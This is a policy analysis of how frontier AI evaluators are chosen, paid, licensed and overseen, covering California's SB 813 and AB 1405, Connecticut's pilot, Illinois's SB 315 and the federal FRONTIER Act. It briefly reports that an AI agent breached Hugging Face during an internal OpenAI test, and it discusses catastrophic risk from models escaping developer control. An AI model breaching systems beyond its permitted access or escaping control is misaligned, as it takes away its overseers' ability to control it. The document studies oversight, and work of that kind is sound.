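Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information. Regulators and courts would treat the findings as evidence and decide the consequences, so the evaluator's report would not itself become a licence.

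The fund also has weaknesses. Most of the bodies in the plan do not exist yet. Evaluators would depend on the administrator for work, so a timid or politically captured administrator could favour timid evaluators. A developer could also commission a second, friendlier report and show that to customers. SEC staff found the same loophole in assigning rating agencies at random. The fund would therefore work best if regulators and courts gave less weight to reports that developers had commissioned themselves.

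Brundage and colleagues put more weight on supervising the auditors. They want a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies to oversee the auditors of listed firms. The AI version would set standards, inspect audits (sometimes by having another auditor repeat the work), and fine auditors or revoke their accreditation. It could pay its staff more than a government agency, and several governments could share in appointing its members.

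An oversight board does not by itself change who hires the auditor, and the original board, in accountancy, has not changed it. Three former chairmen of the SEC told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but the law that created the board did not require it. Brundage and colleagues consider payment by the audited company a significant risk. They list alternatives, including payment by insurers, a public fund or the businesses that use AI, and think insurers and a public fund deserve particular attention. They recommend none of these because there is so little evidence apart from the Gujarat study. In January they called for progress on this by the end of 2026.

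Brundage and colleagues would also limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, which other industries usually cap at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor that worked only for five frontier developers, and equally for each, would get 20% of its fees from each and exceed both limits. It would need other clients or other kinds of work, and they suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold. A pooled fund would address dependence on one client more directly, because the fund would pay the auditor instead of the developer.

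Public evaluation removes the commercial conflict. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and medical software. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where information was sensitive, claims were costly to check, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm, and where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, officials help design the audits, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private bodies do most of this and officials supervise them.

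Frontier AI resembles aviation on most of these points. Stein and colleagues would therefore have public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could run tests that need only ordinary access and audit companies' security and governance. The comparison gives this proposal some support, but it describes who does the auditing in each industry and does not measure how well the audits work. Governments may also have taken over some audits for historical reasons that have little to do with risk.

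The British experience casts doubt on the usual argument against this option, which is staffing, and on Hadfield and Clark's further argument that the public sector is not good at inventing new regulatory technology. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Among the leading non-profit evaluators, METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

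Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading developers each release a new model about every two months, so five of them would produce about 30 releases a year. A body with 100 testers could give each release a little over three person-years of work if it did nothing else. That would probably be enough to test every major model for a few catastrophic risks, but not to audit the companies as well.

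Stein and colleagues want public bodies to do evaluations partly because the work teaches their staff to judge evaluations done by others. This conflicts with the rule, favoured by Kalkar and colleagues, that the body approving evaluators should run no evaluations itself. A government could satisfy both by giving the two jobs to separate agencies and lending the testers to the one that approves evaluators. It could then pay private evaluators from a pooled fund and use its own testers for the most serious risks and for repeat checks. This would cost more than licensing alone, but developers' fees could pay for most of it.

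## State laws in California, Connecticut and Illinois

California, Connecticut and Illinois all passed laws on private AI evaluators in 2026. All three leave the developer to choose and pay its own evaluator, but they attach different consequences to the evaluator's work.

| | California | Connecticut | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire an evaluator? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is a large frontier developer |
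| Does the state vet evaluators? | Yes, if they want IVO status | Yes, and it may approve five at most | No |
| Where do the findings count? | As evidence in any lawsuit over harm | As evidence in private suits over injury or property damage | With the attorney general and emergency officials, who may read the audit report |

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, sponsored California's SB 813, and state senator Jerry McNerney carried it. Under the 2025 version, if a state-recognized private body certified a model, the developer could use the certificate to defend itself in lawsuits over harm from that model. Weil objects that such shields give developers no reason to do more than certification requires, and that objection applies fully to this version.

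By June 2026 the bill no longer included the shield, and McNerney had rebuilt it around a new state commission. According to a July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission's seven members would have included two from AI businesses, an academic, an accountant and the attorney general. The commission would have written a minimum standard for checking that a system met state law and an advanced standard for checking that it substantially exceeded the law. Only IVOs would have been officially recognized as able to assess systems against the advanced standard, and the analysis calls them "effectively super-auditors".

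The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the commission, arguing that a standing body could keep standards current, whereas a statute would go out of date. It also argued that the advanced standard would give careful developers a credible way to show that they were careful. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, praised the plan for the state to set outcomes and accredited experts to check them. This is close to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, except that participation would have been voluntary. Encode, another advocacy group, worried that the governor would appoint nearly all the commissioners, and McNerney agreed to give the legislature two of the seats.

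Business groups criticized the commission. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also objected that the bill didn't specify whether the commission's standards had to go through the state's usual public rule-making. The bill required working groups and the commission could have hired staff, which weakens the first objection. The second is stronger, because a voluntary standard that courts treat as relevant in lawsuits would work partly as a regulation, and companies would have had no formal way to contest it. The committee suggested more staff and a link to the normal rule-making process.

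TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill outright. It argued that a state-specific definition of exceeding the minimum would add to a patchwork of rules, and that California was already negotiating separate audit requirements for companion chatbots.

SB 813 passed in August 2026 without the commission or its two standards, although some commentary in July had called the bill dead. GovBuddy records a final Senate vote of 37 to 0 on 30 August, whereas seven senators had voted against the earlier version. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September. The unanimous vote suggests that dropping the commission removed most of the resistance. It also removed the part of the bill that the Alliance for Secure AI had praised most, since no public body now has the job of writing a standard for safe AI. The Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology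 department, took over choosing IVOs.

### What an IVO may do in California

The July text would have had an IVO judge whether a system kept its risk at an appropriate level. The act instead requires an IVO to have expertise in assessing a system's risks and in identifying the "metrics and methodologies" behind the assessment. Pell, the invented evaluator, could report how often Larkfield's model helped testers with a dangerous task and how Pell counted those cases. Because the act sets no limit on the model's risk, Larkfield and its customers would judge for themselves whether that risk was acceptable.

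The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess risks and explain its method, whether it has enough technical experts, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must publish its criteria, review them regularly and, where practicable, align them with existing audit standards. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including competitors stops one developer from shaping the criteria to suit itself, but it does not address the interest all developers share in keeping the criteria for their assessors undemanding, an interest the colleges that ran ACICS also shared.

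The act defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who checks compliance with state law, but an IVO need not conduct compliance audits to register. The drafters probably wanted technical testing groups to qualify, although most of these groups have never checked whether a company was following a statute.

An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. However, the market rate may not cover a proper evaluation. In Gujarat, the usual fee did not even cover the sampling. If most developers want a cheap report, California's rule would allow fees too low to pay for real testing.

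The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Besides the conflicts, misrepresentations and cybersecurity lapses mentioned earlier, it must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, poor documentation and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. None of these ends a designation automatically, because the agency only has to consider them.

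Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The act doesn't require the report to include findings about any model. The agency could therefore keep Pell designated for years without seeing one of its evaluations, unless a complaint led it to investigate.

### What the audit is worth in court

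The July committee amendments replaced the shield with a clause on audits. Under it, an audit to a standard the agency has identified counts as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system but doesn't settle the case. A law-firm summary on Mondaq calls the clause's exact meaning unclear and suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The clause helps developers less than it seems to. It covers any audit to an identified standard, including one that found problems. If Pell had warned Larkfield about a weakness and Larkfield had released the model anyway, the victims' lawyers could show the jury the warning. For that reason, some developers may prefer a narrow audit or none. Even without the clause, a court would probably have admitted evidence of an audit, because a company's precautions are normally relevant in a negligence case.

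The clause also doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO, so a developer can get the benefit without using the evaluators the rest of the act is designed to identify. It is uncertain which standards count. In the July text, the commission would have published them. The final act has no commission, and the agency only has to identify existing standards while it draws up its criteria. A developer might argue that an audit under ISO/IEC 42001 qualifies, though that standard lets the company set its own objectives.

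No public decision in California depends on an IVO. The state's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and officials can enforce it whether or not an IVO has examined the developer. If the agency ended every IVO designation, no model would leave the market and no developer would breach a duty. An IVO that lost its status would lose business, and its reports would impress its clients' customers less. The risk that IVOs replace state oversight is low for now, but the act also gives the state no power to test models.

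### A register for auditors before any duty to audit

California's legislators tried several times to require AI audits before they regulated auditors. An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers, starting in 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. Legislators dropped this requirement in 2025 in response to opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also removed similar clauses from draft bills on health algorithms and companion chatbots.

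The committee traced these failures to the lack of any framework for deciding who may audit. It drew on a letter from four trade groups, including the Chamber and TechNet, which had opposed AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on auditors. The groups wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no standard procedures or rules of conduct. They had an interest in stressing this, because the lack of a profession is an argument against requiring companies to hire auditors. The claim was still largely true, and AB 1405 as passed addresses much of the problem.

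To register, an auditor must list the laws it audits against, its certifications and its services, and supply a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. It must report material changes within 90 days and keep its audit reports for at least ten years. It may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the audited company for the matter under audit. The report must describe the audit's scope and limits, its results, the fixes for any deficiencies and whether the company followed its own safety standards. The agency can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

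California deems licensed accountants in good standing to meet some of its independence and reporting rules, and the state's accountancy board coordinates enforcement against them. This avoids regulating the same firm twice. But California then relies on an accountancy licence when recognising AI evaluators, and the licence is better evidence of professional conduct than of the ability to judge an AI system.

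The register could cause problems that IVO status cannot, because from 2029 only registered auditors may sell covered audits. An auditor that the agency removes from the register has to stop selling them. If the agency fell behind on applications, lawful audits would be scarce even if there were many competent auditors. That matters little while audits remain voluntary. If the legislature made them compulsory, an unregistered auditor's clients could not comply with the law, and the agency would come under the same pressure that kept weak notified bodies' certificates in force in Europe.

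### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing both laws, Governor Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which requires the agency to publish its IVO requirements, procedures and criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. The order sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the register, though Mondaq's summary gives 1 May in one place and 1 December in another. The ban on unregistered audits still starts in January 2029, so auditors should have about 13 months to register.

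The order creates no enforceable rights against the state, and a later governor can withdraw it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before either deadline. If his successor abandoned the order, the agency would still have to meet the statutory deadline of 1 January 2028 for IVOs.

Newsom also asked the agency to consult national experts and report by 16 November 2026 on changes to state law. It had to consider whether large frontier developers should have IVOs working inside their labs, and whether IVOs should regularly verify a "kill switch" for shutting down a model. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

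The order also required the agency to consider independent verification of the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers must file, under standards "determined to be adequate by an independent verification organization". Under that wording, a private body would have judged the standards as well as the developers. The accompanying press release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), went further and mentioned having third parties write safety plans for developers. An evaluator that wrote a plan and later audited it would be checking its own work, which AB 1405 forbids.

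The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, gave the state a larger role. Its four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, co-inventor of the regulatory market. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's announcement of 18 November, the state rather than the companies should set baseline standards, and developers should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. IVOs would need a licence. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would turn the state's standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings. SB 813 does not guarantee the state those findings.

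The report also recommended considering whether officials should assign evaluators to developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs to keep working with them. Assignment would relieve the commercial part of that pressure, and the state could replace an evaluator without the developer having to find another. This differs from Hadfield's regulatory market, in which developers choose among licensed regulators. The Gujarat evidence would justify a firmer recommendation than considering the idea.

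The panel's funding idea is less convincing. It proposed financing CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. Public computing power could help the state or academics repeat private tests. But the surcharge would make good audits more expensive, and developers that bought cheaper audits would pay less of it. A charge on developers' revenue would avoid this problem.

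Under the recommended shutdown power, officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift it once the danger had passed.

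On paper, officials could use the shutdown power without an evaluator. They would get some evidence from other sources, because the report also proposes cutting the time for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and protecting whistleblowing by contractors and former employees. But someone would still have to interpret that evidence within hours. If the state had no technical staff able to do so, officials would probably phone the IVO already inside the lab and follow its opinion. The state's control of the shutdown power would therefore depend in practice on the quality of its own staff.

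None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the report a starting point and promised to put "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" into law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). McNerney has proposed a new bill that would set safety standards and make evaluations compulsory. On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could begin preparing for bills that had not passed. The legislature convenes on 7 December, and it would probably be up to Becerra whether to call a special session, in which a new law could take effect immediately.

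Under SB 813, a developer can carry on if California withdraws recognition from its IVO. Under the compulsory scheme in the November plan, it would need another licensed IVO, with access and security arrangements in place, to keep developing. The state has designated no IVOs so far, so a law that took effect immediately could require evaluations months before anyone was licensed to do them. Europe's medical device rules had the same problem, even with far more evaluators available.

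### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's legislature chose a smaller measure, a pilot that gives developers only a limited form of evidence for use in court. For example, the state could approve an evaluator to verify safeguards against cyberattacks, and that evaluator could then verify a developer's model.

Criminals then get around the safeguards and use the model to wreck a hospital's equipment. If the hospital sues Larkfield for property damage, Larkfield may show the court Pell's verification, but it can't do so if the state brings an enforcement action over the same attack. Larkfield also can't use the verification against a patient whom the model gave dangerous medical advice, because medical advice is outside Pell's approved scope. A job applicant who claims that the model screened her out unfairly would probably not be suing over injury or property damage, so the verification probably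 wouldn't help Larkfield there either.

California's clause has none of these limits. It covers any action over harm, which could include one brought by the state. Connecticut's approach fits the evidence better, since an evaluator who tested for one danger has learned little about the others. It also leaves public officials entirely free to act, because a verifier's approval has no weight against them. But its reward is small, so a developer facing many kinds of lawsuit may not think verification worth buying, and the programme could attract few customers.

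The official evaluation is due more than two years before the pilot ends in March 2031, which is probably too early to answer the main question of whether the evidence rule made developers more careful or merely helped them in court. For a verification to affect a lawsuit, the state must approve a verifier, the verifier must assess a model, the model must harm someone and the case must reach a judge. Few, if any, cases will have got that far by early 2029. The evaluators will still be able to count applications and review methods.

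Ending the pilot should do little damage, because developers don't need verification to sell a model and future trials would lose only one piece of evidence. Accidents that happened before it ended would be more of a problem. An accident in 2030 might come to trial in 2033, and Larkfield would then rely on the approval of a verifier that nobody had supervised for two years. If that verifier had closed, the hospital's lawyers would have no one to question about its methods.

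### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois required audits before it had a list of auditors, the opposite order from California. Its SB 315 applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like California's SB 53, it requires them to publish, follow and annually update a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It also requires the annual audit that California's legislators had dropped.

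The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviation and the reason for it, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor must also describe its method and the information it reviewed, name the people involved, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency may read it, and the developer must publish a high-level summary.

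OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. An audit of this kind mostly checks whether a company has followed its own framework. That is easier for a company to accept than an outside limit on risk, and a compulsory audit imposes the same cost on its rivals. Anthropic has also asked for more than Illinois requires. In a policy framework of June 2026, it proposed that evaluators give their own assessment of the risks and publish a review of the developer's risk report, with few restrictions on what they may criticise. It also suggested licensing evaluators and paying them from pooled funds. In an essay that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government to block the release of models that fail testing.

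The weakest part of SB 315 is its description of a proper audit. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that has a settled meaning for company accounts. AI auditing has no such standards, as the Californian trade groups had pointed out. The first auditors will probably determine what the phrase means, as the rating agencies did for the Comptroller's 1936 rule, because later auditors will cite what they do in 2028 as accepted practice.

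Illinois has fewer safeguards than Gujarat had when its audits failed. No one licenses auditors in Illinois, so the state has no list from which to remove a careless one. If Pell approved Larkfield without a proper audit in 2028, California could end Pell's IVO designation. Illinois could argue that the audit fell short of the law, but Larkfield could hire Pell again in 2029. Illinois requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest, while California bars people from conducting covered audits if their financial or employment ties would be expected to impair their objectivity.

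Illinois has one advantage over Gujarat, whose pollution board received hundreds of reports that it barely read. Illinois will receive perhaps ten, so a few competent officials could read every one, question the auditor and compare developers' controls. They can also read the developers' published frameworks. Officials are free to disagree with the auditor's finding, so the decision remains theirs as long as the state employs someone able to argue with the report.

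Illinois does not recognise auditors, so it has no recognition to withdraw. The risk there is a shortage of auditors. If competent auditors refused the work, perhaps because they feared being sued for missing a danger, developers could not meet their duty to be audited. The attorney general would then have to punish developers for the auditors' refusal or let the duty lapse. SEC staff faced the same choice in July 2010, when the rating agencies withheld their consent, and suspended the rule within a day. Such a severe shortage seems less likely in Illinois, because the large accountancy firms know well how to check documents and internal controls. They know less about capability tests, but SB 315 does not require those in the audit.

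### One developer in several states

Unless Congress overrides the state laws, Larkfield's situation is a test of TechNet's warning about a patchwork. From 2028 Larkfield must have an Illinois audit. That audit covers much of what a California one would, because SB 315 largely mirrors SB 53. Under SB 813, the agency must accept existing reports for its own purposes where they meet its requirements. To sell the work in California as a check on compliance with Californian law, Pell must be on the register from 2029. Connecticut would accept the result only from one of its five verifiers, and only within that verifier's scope.

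The overlap should keep costs modest for a company of Larkfield's size. The burden is heavier for Pell, a small firm that must satisfy three sets of rules, and it favours big accountancy firms that can spread the paperwork over many clients. TechNet's stronger point was about conflicting ideas of best practice. California avoided most of that conflict by abandoning its advanced standard, though McNerney's new bill may bring state standards back.

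Ohio's HB 628 would create a state scheme for independent verification organizations. Virginia's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have required companies to assess the high-risk AI systems they use, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, relies on a public office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee frontier developers.

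## The FRONTIER Act and federal licences for AI evaluators

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give evaluators a bigger role than any of the three states has. It would require the largest AI developers to hire federally licensed evaluators to judge whether the developers' safety measures are good enough. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test.

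### Two duties

The bill covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. The larger developers must also hire outside evaluators.

| | Compliance audit | Assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent in three years |
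| Who does it | Any competent third party, with no licence | An IVO licensed by the Commerce Department |
| What it decides | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework | Whether the framework and the developer's practices are adequate |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

The very largest developers owe both duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, puts their number at about five.

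Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares the audit to a professor checking that an essay answers the question, and the assessment to grading its argument. The audit closely resembles the one Illinois will require. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer may require the auditor to work on site and forbid copying or note-taking. An auditor could pass a company that followed a weak framework, though the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for what a framework must cover.

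### How much risk is acceptable

An IVO would use the bill's definitions to judge whether a developer acceptably mitigates catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The risk must arise in certain ways, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh this risk, given the probability and size of each.

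Suppose the model from Larkfield, the invented developer, brings $30 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so the model passes. It would still pass if the chance were 1 in 50 and the expected harm $20 billion. If Larkfield could halve the risk for $50 million, the definition wouldn't require it to, since the benefits already outweigh the harm. A test that required every precaution worth its cost would be stricter. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, and the developer would supply much of the evidence of benefits.

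In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill leaves AI companies to weigh these costs and benefits themselves. This is only partly right for the top five companies, because an IVO would make its own judgement. But the developer could still release a model that its IVO had found inadequate, unless the government stepped in.

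### How an IVO would work

To get a licence, Pell, the invented evaluator, would have to submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors, and how it would recommend fixes and keep up with new technology. Panels of experts could advise the Commerce Department on whether to grant or revoke licences. Larkfield would choose among the licensed IVOs. The bill bars result-based fees for the compliance audit but not for IVOs, so any such rule for them would have to come from the department's conflict-of-interest regulations.

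Larkfield would have to give Pell timely access to the staff, systems and unredacted records reasonably necessary for the work. It could impose only narrow security rules, and Pell's report would have to describe any material limit on its access.

Pell would send each report to the government and to Larkfield at the same time, so Larkfield could not hold back a bad finding or negotiate over the final text first. Larkfield would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommendations, and Pell would have another seven to say whether it thought that was enough. If Pell later learned something that overturned an earlier finding, it would have to report again within a week.

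Larkfield could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to reply, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. The government could act if Larkfield broke its own framework or failed to meet the minimum requirements. It would have much less power if the framework met those requirements but Pell still thought it inadequate. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close such gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

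### Losing a licence

The Commerce Department would have to revoke Pell's licence if it found that Pell's plan was misleading, that Pell had seriously departed from the plan or lost its independence, or that Pell's methods were obsolete. It would also have to revoke the licence if models Pell had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. Pell could avoid revocation on that ground only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that Larkfield had failed to carry it out.

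Credit rating agencies never faced a rule like this. Moody's kept its federal status even though most of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. The rule gives an IVO a strong reason to look for problems, but it may also encourage the IVO to list every weakness it can think of so that it can later point to the right one. A developer may take such a list less seriously. The rule also takes effect only after someone discovers that a verified model is unsafe, either by testing it again or because it has caused harm.

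### When there are too few IVOs

The compliance audit would begin within a year of the bill becoming law. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". This avoids one problem Europe had with medical devices, since developers would not face a legal duty before any evaluator existed. But licensing one IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for all five developers. A developer that couldn't find an IVO by the end of that year would be breaking the law, whereas the EU's voluntary code excuses a developer that has searched and found nobody qualified.

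GAO would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were of the industry. The reports would warn Congress of a shortage but would not relieve it.

Suppose there are three IVOs, and Pell serves two of the five developers. If the government revoked Pell's licence, those two would need another IVO immediately, because the bill gives them no grace period. Their models could stay on the market, because the bill doesn't make an IVO's approval a condition of sale. That makes revocation less disruptive than it was for ACICS's colleges, which needed a new accreditor to keep their federal aid. But the two remaining IVOs would have to take on Pell's clients and probably recheck its earlier work.

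If there were only two IVOs and one lost its licence, the government could hardly threaten to revoke the other's, because no developer could comply without it. The SEC was in a similar position with its three rating agencies in 1977. The bill has no fines for a careless IVO, but the Commerce Department's regulations could require an IVO to correct its work. Milder measures like this would be much easier to use than revocation.

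### Immunity for licensed evaluators

If a model assessed by a licensed IVO were involved in a catastrophe, only people who were seriously injured, or representatives of those killed or injured, could sue the IVO over their losses. They would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, and an IVO that had followed the rules and the government's guidance could not be guilty of that as a matter of law. A hospital whose equipment was wrecked by a cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied. The immunity would cover an IVO that held a licence at the time of the assessment, even if it later lost that licence.

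There is a reasonable argument for some protection. A small evaluator could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and in 2010 the rating agencies refused to let issuers use their ratings rather than accept heavier liability. But the bill goes much further than a cap on damages. It is nearly the opposite of Weil's insurance proposal, under which an insurer that judged risk too leniently would pay for its mistakes. With lawsuits mostly ruled out, an IVO's main reasons to be careful would be its reputation and licence.

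### What the government could judge alone

One line in the bill's definitions creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license IVOs and write the rules. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without Senate confirmation. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill provides no money for the office. Developers' registration fees would cover only the cost of registering them. Yet the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, on IVO licences and on which changes to a model or framework count as major.

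Besides incident reports, the office would receive summaries from large developers, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. It could demand an IVO's unredacted report and the material behind it. It could also order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier one, similar to the repeat readings in Gujarat. With two or three IVOs, though, the one repeating an assessment would often be a direct competitor of the one that did it first.

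The bill doesn't give the office power to test a model or inspect a developer itself, whereas the EU's AI Office can already demand a model's weights. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the US office also couldn't use subpoenas to investigate incidents, whereas in aviation one body collects confidential reports and another investigates crashes with legal powers. An Under Secretary who doubted Pell's report could question Pell or listen to a second IVO, but could not check the model directly. The US office would be least able to judge for itself in its first years, when its licensing decisions would shape the whole market.

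The bill doesn't mention the government's existing model testers at CAISI. King argues that CAISI could be useful without being the regulator, by supplying shared test methods, and that Congress should fund it heavily. This would help a great deal but would require a separate law or budget decision.

Emergency orders would test whether the government could judge a model's risk for itself. The Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order, lasting up to 45 days, would need only a preliminary determination. A longer order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. Orders would take effect on delivery, and violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day or, if deliberate, prison.

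The evidence for an order would probably come from an IVO or from the developer. Only IVOs would have a duty to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, and they would cover about five companies. The Secretary could stop any frontier developer's model but might learn too late of a danger from a smaller company's model. The bill would make this the only way any federal body, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds. If the Commerce Department had no experts, no other department could act in its place.

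### The case for the bill

King, like Fathom, mainly praises the bill for leaving technical standards to competing evaluators instead of fixing them in law. King adds that people who have worked at AI companies, insurers and government institutes would have a reason to start new IVOs. Competition would then reward good ones, King argues, because no developer wants an evaluator that is slow, incompetent or expensive. This argument leaves out rigour, which developers may not want to pay for. King relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep evaluators rigorous, but that is open to Weil's objection that officials must be able to recognise shoddy work.

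The bill is a large improvement on current federal law, which does not require developers to submit to outside assessment. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Under the bill, an IVO's approval does not protect developers from lawsuits, so a favourable report would not legally replace a decision by a court or official.

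King finds gaps in the FRONTIER Act's coverage. A company that had spent more than $10 billion but earned little revenue would not need an IVO. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

### What changed from the June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The table compares the bill with Trahan and Obernolte's summary of the draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft's own transparency and audit rules would have expired after three years.

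| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Money and staff | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, fees from IVOs and developers, higher pay for experts | No funding or special pay, only registration fees |
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Only the very largest developers |
| Who audits compliance | The licensed IVO | Any competent third party |
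| Power to halt a model | None | Emergency orders |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| State laws overridden | Those aimed at AI model development, for three years | Those on three frontier-safety subjects, with no end date |

The July bill would need fewer IVOs, so a shortage is less likely. But it would give the government a harder task by empowering it to halt models, while dropping the money and expertise that would have helped. The loss of whistleblower protection would also make that task harder, because employees who can warn officials of a danger without going through an evaluator would risk their jobs by doing so.

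### Overriding state audit laws

The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt, or override, some state laws on AI. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, third-party auditing and incident reporting. King takes this to mean future state laws. But Rep. Trahan's summary lists existing laws as targets, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so a court might have to decide what "new" means.

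California's and Connecticut's voluntary schemes would probably survive, because they don't oblige developers to do anything. California's register of auditors might survive too, because it regulates auditors, not developers. The compulsory testing in California's November plan would be barred. The state might still be able to create its proposed shutdown power, which isn't one of the three subjects, but it would lack the evaluations on which to base an order.

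ARI objects that the state laws would stop applying at once, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop. But the gap would be shorter than that suggests. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, the government would have had until 30 June to set up incident reporting, and large developers would have needed frameworks and a first audit by January 2028. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, and no state yet requires the kind of assessment an IVO would make. The immediate loss would be up to a year of state rules on frameworks and half a year of state incident reports.

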